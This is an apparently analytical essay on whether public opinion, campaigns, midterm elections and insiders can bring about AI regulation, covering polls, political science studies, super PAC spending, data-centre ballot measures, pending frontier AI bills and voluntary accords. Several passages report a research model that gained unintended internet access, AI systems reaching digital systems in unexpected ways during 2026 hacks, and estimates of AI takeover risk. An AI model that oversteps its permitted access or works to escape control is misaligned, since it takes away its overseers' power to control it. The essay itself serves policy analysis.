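Attitudes are the least promising target for campaigns, because they usually change slowly and general support for AI regulation is already high. Campaigns would do better to defend that support and direct it toward a specific proposal, with help from politicians in both parties.

The salience of an issue can rise much faster than opinion changes, but there is less evidence that campaigns can raise it on purpose. *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* reports a randomised trial in Britain in which some people read a news article about environmental protests. If the reported changes are in percentage points, the share naming the environment as one of the country's top problems rose 13 points from 13%. Support for environmental policies rose three points, while the share who saw themselves as environmentalists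 fell five. Concern about climate change and willingness to act did not measurably change.

The protests therefore seem to have made people think about the environment without making them care more about it. People who have just read an article on a subject are likely to have it in mind when a pollster asks about the country's problems. To keep AI's salience high for months, campaigners would need a steady supply of news. They can create some by organising protests and helping whistleblowers reach journalists, but they can't control when the next incident happens, such as an AI system hacking a company.

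Campaigns can most realistically aim to change the behaviour of an active minority, because they can start with people who already agree and don't need many of them. Suppose 60,000 people usually vote in a party's primary for a seat in Congress, and the leading candidate would win by 2,000 votes. If a group persuades 3,000 supporters of AI regulation who would otherwise have stayed at home to vote for the runner-up, the result changes, though the difference would be too small to show up in a national poll. Finding those 3,000 people and getting them to vote would be hard, but a few dozen organisers could attempt it in one election cycle.

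## Does public opinion change policy, and has it changed AI policy?

American governments often do what most people want, especially on issues that many voters are watching. But a majority finds it easier to stop a change than to get one, and organised groups can defeat a majority that isn't paying attention. AI policy has followed this pattern so far. Public opposition has blocked data centres and helped defeat a ban on state AI laws, but Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI (the most capable models).

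### What the research finds

Page and Shapiro, who found that opinion usually moves slowly, also studied whether policy moves with it. *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy* (1983) examined 357 changes in American opinion between 1935 and 1979 and checked whether policy had changed a year later. Policy moved in the same direction as opinion in 43% of cases, moved in the opposite direction in 22%, and stayed the same in 33%. When policy changed, it therefore moved in the same direction as opinion about two-thirds of the time, compared with half if opinion made no difference. That share rose to about nine in ten when opinion had changed by 20 points or more.

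This doesn't prove that opinion caused the policies. A war or a recession can change both, and a president can win the public over to something the government already plans to do. Page and Shapiro concluded that opinion influenced policy more than policy influenced opinion, but they warned against assuming that the government responds to the public on every issue. Their results also suggest modest expectations for AI. Support for more AI regulation rose by six points between December 2025 and October 2026, the smallest change they would have counted, and policy followed changes of that size only slightly more often than chance would predict.

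Public opinion seems to affect policy more when an issue is salient. Paul Burstein's *The Impact of Public Opinion on Public Policy* (2003) reviewed 30 studies and found that opinion affected policy in about three-quarters of the cases tested. The effect remained after researchers accounted for parties and lobby groups, and it was stronger on salient issues, though only a few of the studies had measured salience. Burstein later argued in *Why Estimates of the Impact of Public Opinion on Public Policy Are Too High* (2006) that this research relies on issues that pollsters thought worth asking about. Congress also decides many issues that pollsters have never asked about, and the public probably has much less influence on those.

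*Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, found that the opinions of middle-income Americans seemed to affect policy a good deal when considered alone, but had almost no effect after accounting for the opinions of affluent Americans and the positions of interest groups. The study covered 1,779 proposed policy changes that pollsters had asked about between 1981 and 2002. For each proposal, Gilens and Page estimated support among middle-income Americans and among people richer than nine in ten Americans, recorded which of 43 powerful interest groups took a side, and checked whether the government adopted the proposal within four years.

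Critics replied that the method couldn't support such a strong claim. Middle-income and affluent Americans usually want the same things, so it is hard to tell whose opinion affected policy. Omar Bashir (2015) ran simulations and found that the analysis would greatly underestimate the influence of average citizens. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) looked at the 185 proposals on which the two groups disagreed. The rich got their way on 53% of them and the middle class on 47%.

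This dispute is mostly about income, and AI regulation doesn't obviously divide rich voters from middle-income ones. It matters more here that Gilens and Page also found that even when 80% of Americans favoured a change, they got it only about 43% of the time, because a new law has to get through committees, two chambers and a president, and opponents can block it at any stage. So Quinnipiac's finding that 86% favour independent safety standards for AI companies is weak evidence that Congress will require them.

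### Quiet politics

Pepper Culpepper, a political scientist, argues that business is most likely to get its way when voters pay little attention. His book *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) examines the rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. Hardly any voters followed the subject, and company managers usually got the rules they wanted. Politicians relied on managers for expertise, governments put them on the committees that wrote the rules, and journalists had little reason to look closely. Executive pay, by contrast, angered voters. Politicians then had something to gain by opposing managers, who could no longer settle the matter in private.

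AI policy includes both kinds of issue. Neighbours can see and hear a data centre, and they may blame it for their electricity bills. A rule on frontier AI depends on details that few voters will read about, such as who chooses the auditors or how dangerous a model must be before the government can block it. Voters could demand a law, get one with a reassuring name, and never learn that AI companies had written the important definitions.

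In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) called the draft much weaker than a bill already before the House and argued that it might make it legally harder to stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. This is one critic's reading of a draft, but the episode resembles Culpepper's account in that a company with unusual expertise offered legislators ready-made text in private, and wider criticism came only after the leak.

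### The fight over state AI laws

The public's side has done best in fights over pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws. In May 2025, the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Supporters said 50 different sets of rules would slow American companies and help China. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, led the effort in the Senate.

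An unusual mix of groups opposed the moratorium. Forty state attorneys general from both parties objected, as did 17 Republican governors and about 260 state legislators. So did Republican populists such as Senator Josh Hawley, child-safety groups, unions, and musicians worried about AI copies of their voices. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a five-year version with Cruz that exempted some laws protecting children and artists, then abandoned it a day later. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

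The 99–1 vote is weak evidence that public opinion changes policy. A YouGov poll for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative group that opposed the moratorium, found that voters opposed it by about three to one. But AI had low salience at the time, and few voters can have been following one clause in a huge budget bill. The organised opposition came largely from state officials defending their own powers. The margin also exaggerates the depth of the opposition, because Cruz himself voted to remove the clause once it was clear he had lost. Still, the officials and campaign groups held the popular position, so a Republican senator could join them without much fear of the voters back home.

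Supporters of pre-emption kept trying. They failed to add it to Congress's annual defence bill that December. The bill did include some AI provisions, but these concerned how the military and intelligence agencies use AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*. President Trump then ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft called the Great American AI Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a clause in it that would have overridden, for three years, state laws on developing AI models.

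The draft displeased industry, civil society groups and unions, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered it the best federal framework for frontier AI so far, but thought its pre-emption clause would make it do more harm than good. In September, a coalition that included the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wrote to Senate leaders to demand binding standards. The coalition cited "rising public concern" as a reason not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones. None of the three main frontier AI bills before Congress in early December would override stronger state laws.

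The proposed period of pre-emption fell from ten years to five to three, and then the leading bills no longer included pre-emption. Public concern rose during the later part of this shift and probably contributed to it. But Democrats lead all three December bills, so Republicans may well ask for pre-emption again in exchange for their votes.

### What happened in the 2026 midterms

The November 2026 elections were voters' first big chance to reward or punish politicians over AI. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates, put $79 million of AI money into 68 House and Senate seats. Most of the money came from two rival networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national standard. Its largest donors include investors Marc Andreessen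 and Ben Horowitz, as well as OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

Leading the Future and Public First had their biggest fight in the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th District. One candidate, state legislator Alex Bores, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's safety law for frontier AI. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge 2026) puts spending on Bores at $21.3 million of the $50.7 million the two networks spent on primaries. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher.

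According to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), the result was not a vote against AI safety, because Lasher had campaigned on it too. Voters who cared about the issue could reasonably have chosen either candidate. A legislator elsewhere might still conclude that writing an AI safety law attracts millions of dollars in hostile advertising, and decide not to write one.

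After the primaries, the networks largely avoided close races. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election seats. The main exception was South Carolina, where American Mission (Leading the Future's Republican arm) and a group that supports data centres spent $4.8 million to help Republican senator Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by 51.1% to 46.7%.

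Sataua's results for four competitive races show how hard it is to find a pattern that concerns AI:

| Race | AI super PAC spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Graham (Republican), from American Mission and a pro-data-centre group | Andrews (Democrat) won by 4.4 points |
| Nebraska, Senate | $0.3 million for Pete Ricketts (Republican), from Public First | Ricketts beat an independent by 6.6 points |
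| Florida, 25th District | $0.3 million for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat), from Leading the Future; $0.9 million for Scott Singer (Republican), from Public First | Moskowitz won by 5.1 points |
| Montana, 1st District | $0.6 million for Aaron Flint (Republican), from Leading the Future | Flint conceded, trailing Sam Forstag (Democrat) by 5.8 points |

If voters had been punishing candidates for taking money from opponents of regulation, Moskowitz should have been at risk of losing. He won, and the Republican whom the pro-safety network had backed with three times as much money lost. Democrats won all three races between a Democrat and a Republican. Predicting that Public First's candidates would win and Leading the Future's would lose also gives the right result in three races, but the wrong one in Moskowitz's Florida race. Four races are too few to settle the matter, but they give no reason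 to think that AI money mattered more than party.

Voters backed restrictions or bans on data centres in 40 of the 41 local ballot measures counted in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Ohio had 21 of the measures. Conneaut, Defiance and two other Ohio towns banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and five more, including Piqua and Urbana, banned data centres entirely. Illinois had seven measures, some of which were only advisory.

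### Was it AI or the swing to the Democrats?

Democrats won both chambers of Congress and took Senate seats in Texas, South Carolina and Iowa, but they had several advantages unrelated to AI. Garofalo (2026), in *The Data Center Revolt Foretold the Election Results*, lists high prices, the war in Iran and the usual midterm losses of the president's party, though he thinks few people expected such a large victory. Most voters were exasperated with Trump, according to PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026).

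AI companies and their critics both had reason to see AI's influence in the results. *Newsweek* had rated members of Congress on a scale from AI sceptic to AI booster, and its article *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost were boosters. That figure means little unless we know what share of the Republicans who survived similar races were also boosters. If 85% of all Republicans in close seats were boosters, we would expect about 13 of 15 losers to be boosters even if no voter had thought about AI. *Newsweek*'s ratings also show that Republicans were far friendlier to data centres than Democrats were, so Republican losses were bound to look like a defeat for data centres.

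The effect of campaign spending is also hard to separate from the effect of party. Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, found that pro-AI groups had spent $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats, while AI-sceptic groups had spent $9 million attacking Republicans and under $1 million attacking Democrats. Any swing to the Democrats would therefore make the pro-AI groups look unpopular and the sceptics look effective.

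Cryptocurrency super PACs are a useful comparison because they spent heavily in the same elections for a different industry. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that Fairshake, the largest of them, lost three of its four competitive general-election races. These losses fit a swing against Republicans better than a revolt against technology money in general. White had wondered about such a revolt after the primaries and thought November gave a clearer answer, but all three of Fairshake's losing candidates were Republicans. In competitive primaries, where a national swing between the parties can't decide the result, nearly two-thirds of crypto money had backed winners. *‘This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that candidates with other wealthy backers lost too, including Elon Musk's choice in Texas.

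Exit polls suggest that data centres played a more limited role. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, and that most people who opposed having one nearby voted for Democrats. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) took such answers to mean that the issue had been important. Yet most Republicans also opposed a data centre in their community, and they still voted overwhelmingly Republican. In the Associated Press poll reported in PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about 4 in 10 voters chose the economy as the single most important issue facing the country and about 3 in 10 chose the state of democracy, leaving about 3 in 10 for all other issues.

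Data centres could still have decided some close contests. Sherrod Brown made them central to his winning Senate campaign in Ohio, and called his opponent "the face of data centers". Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had also promised to be tough on data centres (PBS News, *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead*, 2026). Aronoff's *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?* (2026) points to a surprise Democratic win in New Jersey's 2nd District. An effect is most likely in races like these, but picking out winners who talked about data centres can't show how they would have done if they hadn't.

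A better test would compare places that had a data-centre dispute with similar places that didn't. Suppose Democrats gained eight points since the previous midterms in Ohio counties with a dispute, and six points in otherwise similar counties. The general swing would account for about six points, and data centres for perhaps two. Two points could decide a close race, but wouldn't explain Andrews's win in South Carolina by more than four.

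The local measures are the clearest evidence that voters will act on data centres, because no party label appears beside a proposed ban. Voters elsewhere would probably be less supportive of a ban, since campaigners organise such measures where opposition is already strong. But Ohio as a whole seems to lean the same way, as 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on building new data centres in an October poll by Bowling Green State University.

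### What lawmakers think voters want

Legislators can only respond to public opinion they know about. In Punchbowl News's April 2026 survey, 6% of senior congressional staff put AI or data centres among voters' top three issues, with little difference between Democratic staff (7%) and Republican staff (5%). Staff thought energy, crime and tariffs would all matter more.

Staff in the same Punchbowl News survey made a worse misjudgment about democracy. Only 5% expected voting rights or protecting democracy to be among voters' top three issues, but in November about 3 in 10 voters called the state of democracy the most important issue facing the country. The questions differed and were asked seven eventful months apart, but a gap this large suggests that experienced staff can be badly wrong about what voters care about.

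Political scientists have found similar errors. *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (Broockman and Skovron, 2018) found that American politicians of both parties thought their constituents were more conservative than they were. *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2019) surveyed senior congressional staff and found that many misjudged what their constituents wanted, including on background checks for gun buyers and limits on carbon dioxide. Staff who had more contact with business groups tended to make larger mistakes. An office that hears about AI mainly from AI companies may therefore underestimate how many of its voters want regulation.

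Elections can correct such mistakes or create new ones. If legislators believe that "Data Center Darline" lost because of data centres, they will be more careful about data centres, whether or not the belief is true. Their fear of super PACs also depends on what they believe. White argues that much of the crypto industry's power in Congress came from its reputation for winning, which the midterms damaged. Leading the Future's reputation has probably suffered too, and Stan reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. So the elections may make AI regulation more likely even if AI changed very few votes.

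In December, Republican congressman Nathaniel Moran argued that his party should answer voters' worries about AI with safeguards if it wants to win in 2028, while Trahan argued that Democrats can't wait until then to deliver them. Both essays appeared in a series on the 2028 election in *Transformer*, which covers AI policy and clearly wants candidates to take the subject seriously.

### Where federal law stands

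By December 2025, the only enacted federal law listed in Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2025) was the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones. It does not address frontier AI. Congress became more active in 2026 but passed little. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven AI bills had cleared House committees by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor.

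Several senators were pursuing AI bills, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for any of them. John Kennedy, a Republican, was preparing a bill to require a "kill switch" for AI, the independent Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, and Hawley had a safety bill. In the week after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their bill (Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

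Over the same autumn, Trump moved from denying the danger of AI to accepting some safeguards, mostly through voluntary commitments such as the White House Accord that companies signed in September. On September 14, the Associated Press reported that he had called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". Three weeks later he announced a task force on AI, and in early November Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China. But on November 19, after the election, Bloomberg reported that he had told foreign leaders "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

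Trump administration officials had dismissed the national security risks of AI and concentrated on overriding state laws. Bullock dates a remarkable shift among them to April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. Public pressure may have contributed to this shift, but it can't have started it, because Navigator's polling shows that AI was still a low priority for most voters that August.

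Congress also began work on frontier AI before the public was paying much attention. On July 23, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues from both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act, which took the parts of their June draft that dealt with the most powerful models. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that only seven weeks had passed since the draft, which is fast for Congress. Public concern grew in the following months, and the proposals became tougher. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe the three main ones in early December:

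| Bill | Sponsors | Main powers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Trahan (Democrat) | Independent organisations check models; the government can block dangerous ones | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Companies need approval before releasing an advanced model | No Republican sponsor |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Government staff test models inside companies; the government can limit how fast AI capabilities grow | Most measures start after 18 months |

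The SAFE AI Act would go furthest. It would let the government require meaningful human oversight of AI research, which could amount to a ban on fully automating it. It would also make developers liable when their models unintentionally harm other people. Six months earlier, a bill like this would have seemed unlikely to get a Republican sponsor. Hashim and colleagues see the new proposals as evidence that politicians have moved from vague concern to serious legislation.

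None of the three is law. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Congress needs two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto. Trump's statement on November 19 suggests he might well veto the SAFE AI Act. The bill has one Republican sponsor, far short of the Republican support it needs.

### Has public anger produced rules or only obstacles?

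Voters have mostly succeeded in blocking changes. Towns have banned data centres, and the Senate removed a clause that would have pre-empted state laws. The American political system makes it easy to keep things as they are. This now favours AI companies, because a binding rule on frontier AI would require a new law.

California enacted a law in September 2025, and New York enacted the RAISE Act that December, both requiring the largest frontier AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of an emerging consensus around publishing such plans. But only 7% of Americans put AI among their top five issues in December 2025, so voter anger doesn't explain these laws very well. Legislators, experts and advocates played a larger part, though broad voter support surely helped. The laws are also fairly mild, as one might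 expect when companies can lobby over details that few voters follow.

Opposition to data centres is a poor substitute for opposition to dangerous AI. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) reports that voters who backed local limits worried about energy bills, land use and local control. In a CNBC poll quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026), nearly 55% of Trump's MAGA supporters wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress works on rules, and 27% wanted a pause. Only 29% would support a data centre within ten miles of their home. Many of these voters seem to object to having a data centre nearby but not to companies building powerful AI.

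A company that loses a site in Ohio can look for one in another state or abroad. If enough places refuse, a shortage of computing power could slow AI development, which some safety advocates would welcome. But companies that still got enough computing power would face no new duty to test their models. Slower construction would also affect hospitals' and schools' use of AI, as well as the most dangerous research. And politicians could satisfy many voters who oppose data centres by making the centres pay for their own electricity, while doing nothing about frontier models.

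On a more hopeful reading for advocates, fights over data centres have taught politicians that voters will punish them for siding with AI companies, and legislators may apply that lesson to safety bills. Environmental concern could also bring in people who had no interest in AI before. In a September AP-NORC poll, 53% of Americans were very or extremely concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from 41% a year earlier (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026, *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms*). However, Democrats account for much of the increase, so a campaign built on environmental concern might lose some of the Republican support that a frontier AI law needs.

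It is too early to say that public pressure for frontier rules has failed. AI's salience rose sharply only between August and October 2026, and the Congress elected in November has not yet met. Page and Shapiro allowed a year for policy to follow opinion, while Gilens and Page allowed four, so the fair time to judge would be autumn 2027 by the first measure and 2030 by the second. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027, so a political system responding to voters at its normal speed might still act too late.

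## Can elites and insiders govern AI without the public?

Officials and AI companies can act within weeks, and in 2026 they sometimes did so before most voters were paying attention. But most of their commitments were voluntary, and several of their quickest steps came while the public was alarmed. Relying on elites and insiders therefore looks more promising for early, modest measures than for binding rules that cost companies a lot.

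### How officials come to act

Segerie's July 2026 post on political will describes the elite route as a series of levels that policymakers move through. Those at Level 0 have at least had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk from AI. The few at Level 3 act on that risk, as Hawley, Blumenthal and Sanders did by introducing bills. To reach Level 3, a policymaker has to accept that the danger is real and decide that it deserves time and political capital. Segerie expects a single half-hour meeting with a minister's chief of staff to achieve almost nothing, so advocates have to return several times and get other people to make the same case independently.

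Persuading elites is attractive because the audience is small. Segerie thinks that the 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers in the world matter most, and estimates that a majority of them have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. Suppose 1,000 people each needed ten meetings. Getting those meetings would be the hard part, but twenty advocates who managed two a day could hold all 10,000 in a working year, whereas moving national opinion by one point might take 36,000 canvassers.

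By July 2026, 40 members of the US Congress, or about 7%, had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023. Segerie says the count doubles roughly every 5.5 months, which would bring it to half of Congress by about October 2027. But growth from five members to 40 is only three doublings in about three and a half years, an average of 14 months each, so the 5.5-month rate can describe only the recent part of the rise. At the 14-month rate, the count would reach half of Congress in autumn 2029.

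Members can also discuss a danger without believing in it. Segerie puts these public discussions at Level 0 or 1 and counts only about three members at Level 3. The hacks and warnings that followed in the summer and autumn have probably raised both numbers.

### Briefing lawmakers in Britain and Canada

ControlAI (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, has lobbied lawmakers on a large scale with fewer than 15 staff. It contacted every British lawmaker, told those who agreed to meet that superintelligence could cause human extinction, and asked them to support a public statement. By March 2026 it had briefed 279 lawmakers in several countries and more than 90 US congressional offices. About half of the British lawmakers it briefed later supported the campaign, which had more than 110 British supporters. The House of Lords had also held two debates on the subject.

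The success rate probably exaggerates how easy lawmakers are to persuade, because those who agree to a meeting are likely to be more sympathetic than those who refuse, and supporting a statement commits them to little. ControlAI also used public pressure, with more than 30,000 people in Britain and the United States contacting their lawmakers through its website, so we can't tell from its results what private briefings can do alone.

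One AI researcher, Samuel Buteau, led ControlAI's work in Canada. The group briefed more than 120 MPs and senators in just over nine months, and its staff testified to four parliamentary committees. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* asks Canada to negotiate a verified international ban on superintelligence. Its supporters include Liberals, Conservatives and a Bloc Québécois MP who signed for all of the party's MPs. At one committee hearing, Connor Leahy, now ControlAI's US director, called for an international agreement that would also restrict AI systems that improve themselves, according to the House of Commons.

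The British campaign has gone further but has not won over the government. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham in September. They asked him to back a bill banning superintelligence and to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek an international agreement. The government said the bill was not the right approach.

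Eleven weeks later, Burnham told MPs that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point". He promised to put AI safety at the top of the G20 agenda and to chair a new cabinet committee on AI (Self, 2026, *Burnham*). He wanted countries to agree on human control, openness about risks, independent checks and preventing misuse. He did not propose a ban, so this was about half of what the letter requested.

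ControlAI's supporters may have made it easier for Burnham to speak, but other influences were more direct. Two days earlier he had talked to Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis. The government's AI Security Institute had warned him that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it. Hackers had also just attacked Britain's welfare department, and Burnham said they had used AI tools.

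### Asilomar

The best-known case of experts restricting their own research comes from molecular biology. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into bacteria that live in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, phoned Berg to ask what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and Berg postponed the experiment. Two years later, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer showed that putting foreign DNA into bacteria was fairly easy, so many laboratories would soon be able to do it.

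In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to stop two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other gave them DNA from tumour viruses. No law required researchers to comply, but as far as anyone knows, they did.

About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide what should replace the pause. Many resisted any rules until the last evening, when lawyers explained that they could be liable if somebody got ill. The next day they agreed that experiments judged riskier would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and that researchers would put off the most dangerous experiments. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, turned the agreement into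 guidelines in June 1976, 23 months after Berg's letter. A laboratory that broke them could lose its funding.

On the day the NIH released the guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on Harvard's plan to build a laboratory for some of the riskier experiments. Mayor Alfred Vellucci objected that residents had had no say, and some Harvard biologists also opposed the laboratory. The council asked for a three-month halt, which it later extended, and the city set up a review board of residents, most without scientific training. After months of testimony, the board recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with a few extra safeguards. The council adopted these recommendations as law in February 1977.

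Experts can restrict their own work before the public demands it, but the biologists had an easier task than AI researchers would. Relatively few people did the research, most of them depended on government money, and hardly anyone was making a profit from it yet. A pause in AI development could cost companies billions, and the government can't enforce it by withdrawing grants.

The public dispute also improved on what the experts had arranged. The Cambridge law covered everyone who did such research in the city, including companies that took no NIH money and so were not bound by the NIH guidelines. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills to do the same nationally, but scientists lobbied against them and none passed. From 1978 the NIH relaxed its rules because the experiments had caused no known harm.

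### What staff can do inside a company

Employees who see a danger can collect evidence, build safeguards and try to persuade managers to delay a model. If that fails, they can go to the board, or resign and tell the public. In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, considers how much such employees could achieve at a careless company. He imagines a company in a hurry where only about ten employees take seriously the danger that AI might turn against its developers.

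These ten employees have little money and even less authority. They can introduce only cheap safeguards that barely inconvenience their colleagues, because managers must find it easier to tolerate the ten than to fire them. They can also show colleagues evidence of the danger and use safety research from outside the company. Shlegeris thinks ten thoughtful people could reduce the risk substantially.

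Some readers of the post thought this was far too optimistic. They argued that almost every useful safeguard makes somebody's work harder, and that a rushed company wouldn't give the group much computing power. Managers might also hide important projects from the group or stop hiring people who share its views. One reader expected ten randomly chosen safety researchers to accomplish little, and another agreed that some of the ten would need unusual political skill.

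Managers can do much more than this when they are worried themselves. In August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its training, according to Axios. It paused again from September 20 to October 1, stopping the training and testing of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the changes that followed. The company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. No legislature could have acted that fast. But OpenAI also decided for itself when the danger had passed and training could resume.

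It isn't clear how much ordinary staff contributed to those decisions. In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026), Axios reported that many employees of the two companies doubted that their strongest models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop. The article doesn't establish what share of staff held either view, and even a large number of doubters may not be able to stop a project.

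Staff were also debating whether to keep the strongest models for internal use. That would protect customers from a dangerous model, but the company could still use the model to build a more powerful one, and outsiders would learn less about what it could do. Anthropic itself said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. If companies keep models internal anyway, employees may be the only people who know enough to object.

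### What might political will be worth?

Ryan Greenblatt, who also works at Redwood Research, has estimated how much the risk of an AI takeover depends on political will. He put the risk at about 45% under his Plan D, which resembles today's world, with perhaps ten people in each company trying to introduce safety measures. Under Plan A, governments enforce a strong international agreement and slow development. He first put the risk under that plan at about 7%, but by July 2026 he had raised it to about 19%.

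These figures are one researcher's judgement, and no data on AI takeovers exist to check them against. The Plan A figure nearly tripled within a year, although Greenblatt defined the scenarios somewhat differently the second time, so neither version is very reliable. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size, but it follows largely from the assumption that more time and care would make AI safer. Greenblatt also warns that the benefit depends heavily on how well governments carry out the plan.

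Taken at face value, his estimates are discouraging for anyone who relies on insiders alone. Plan D already includes the ten concerned employees, and the risk is still 45%. Even on the later estimate, Plan A cuts that risk by more than half, but it requires governments to keep imposing large costs on companies.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, three weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. At first it had no deadlines. Officials and the companies agreed on some at a meeting on December 3, as reported in *White House says AI labs will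 hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026):

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee review compliance |

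The controls are well targeted. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that they should "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Such access is what went wrong in the hacks of 2026. The accord is also fast. Its first deadline falls about three months after the signing, whereas most of the SAFE AI Act would start only after 18 months.

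The commitments are weak. Each company hires its own auditor and sets its own internal standards, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet every December deadline by naming a team, signing a contract and publishing a timetable, without making any model safer. The first real test will be whether the auditors get access to unreleased models, and whether the problems they find have any consequences.

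Still, a later law could use the auditors and standards that companies set up now. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making the accord binding. Trump's opposition in November to "robust regulation" makes that less likely.

### How long do promises last?

Executives can usually withdraw the voluntary promises they make. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse military drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in February 2025. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control superintelligence, but it disbanded the team ten months later.

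Governments change course too, so an adviser who wins over a president has no guarantee that the agreement will last. President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety lasted until Trump revoked it on the first day of his second term. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that in May 2026 Trump postponed signing an order on AI oversight because he had doubts about the policy, then signed one less than two weeks later.

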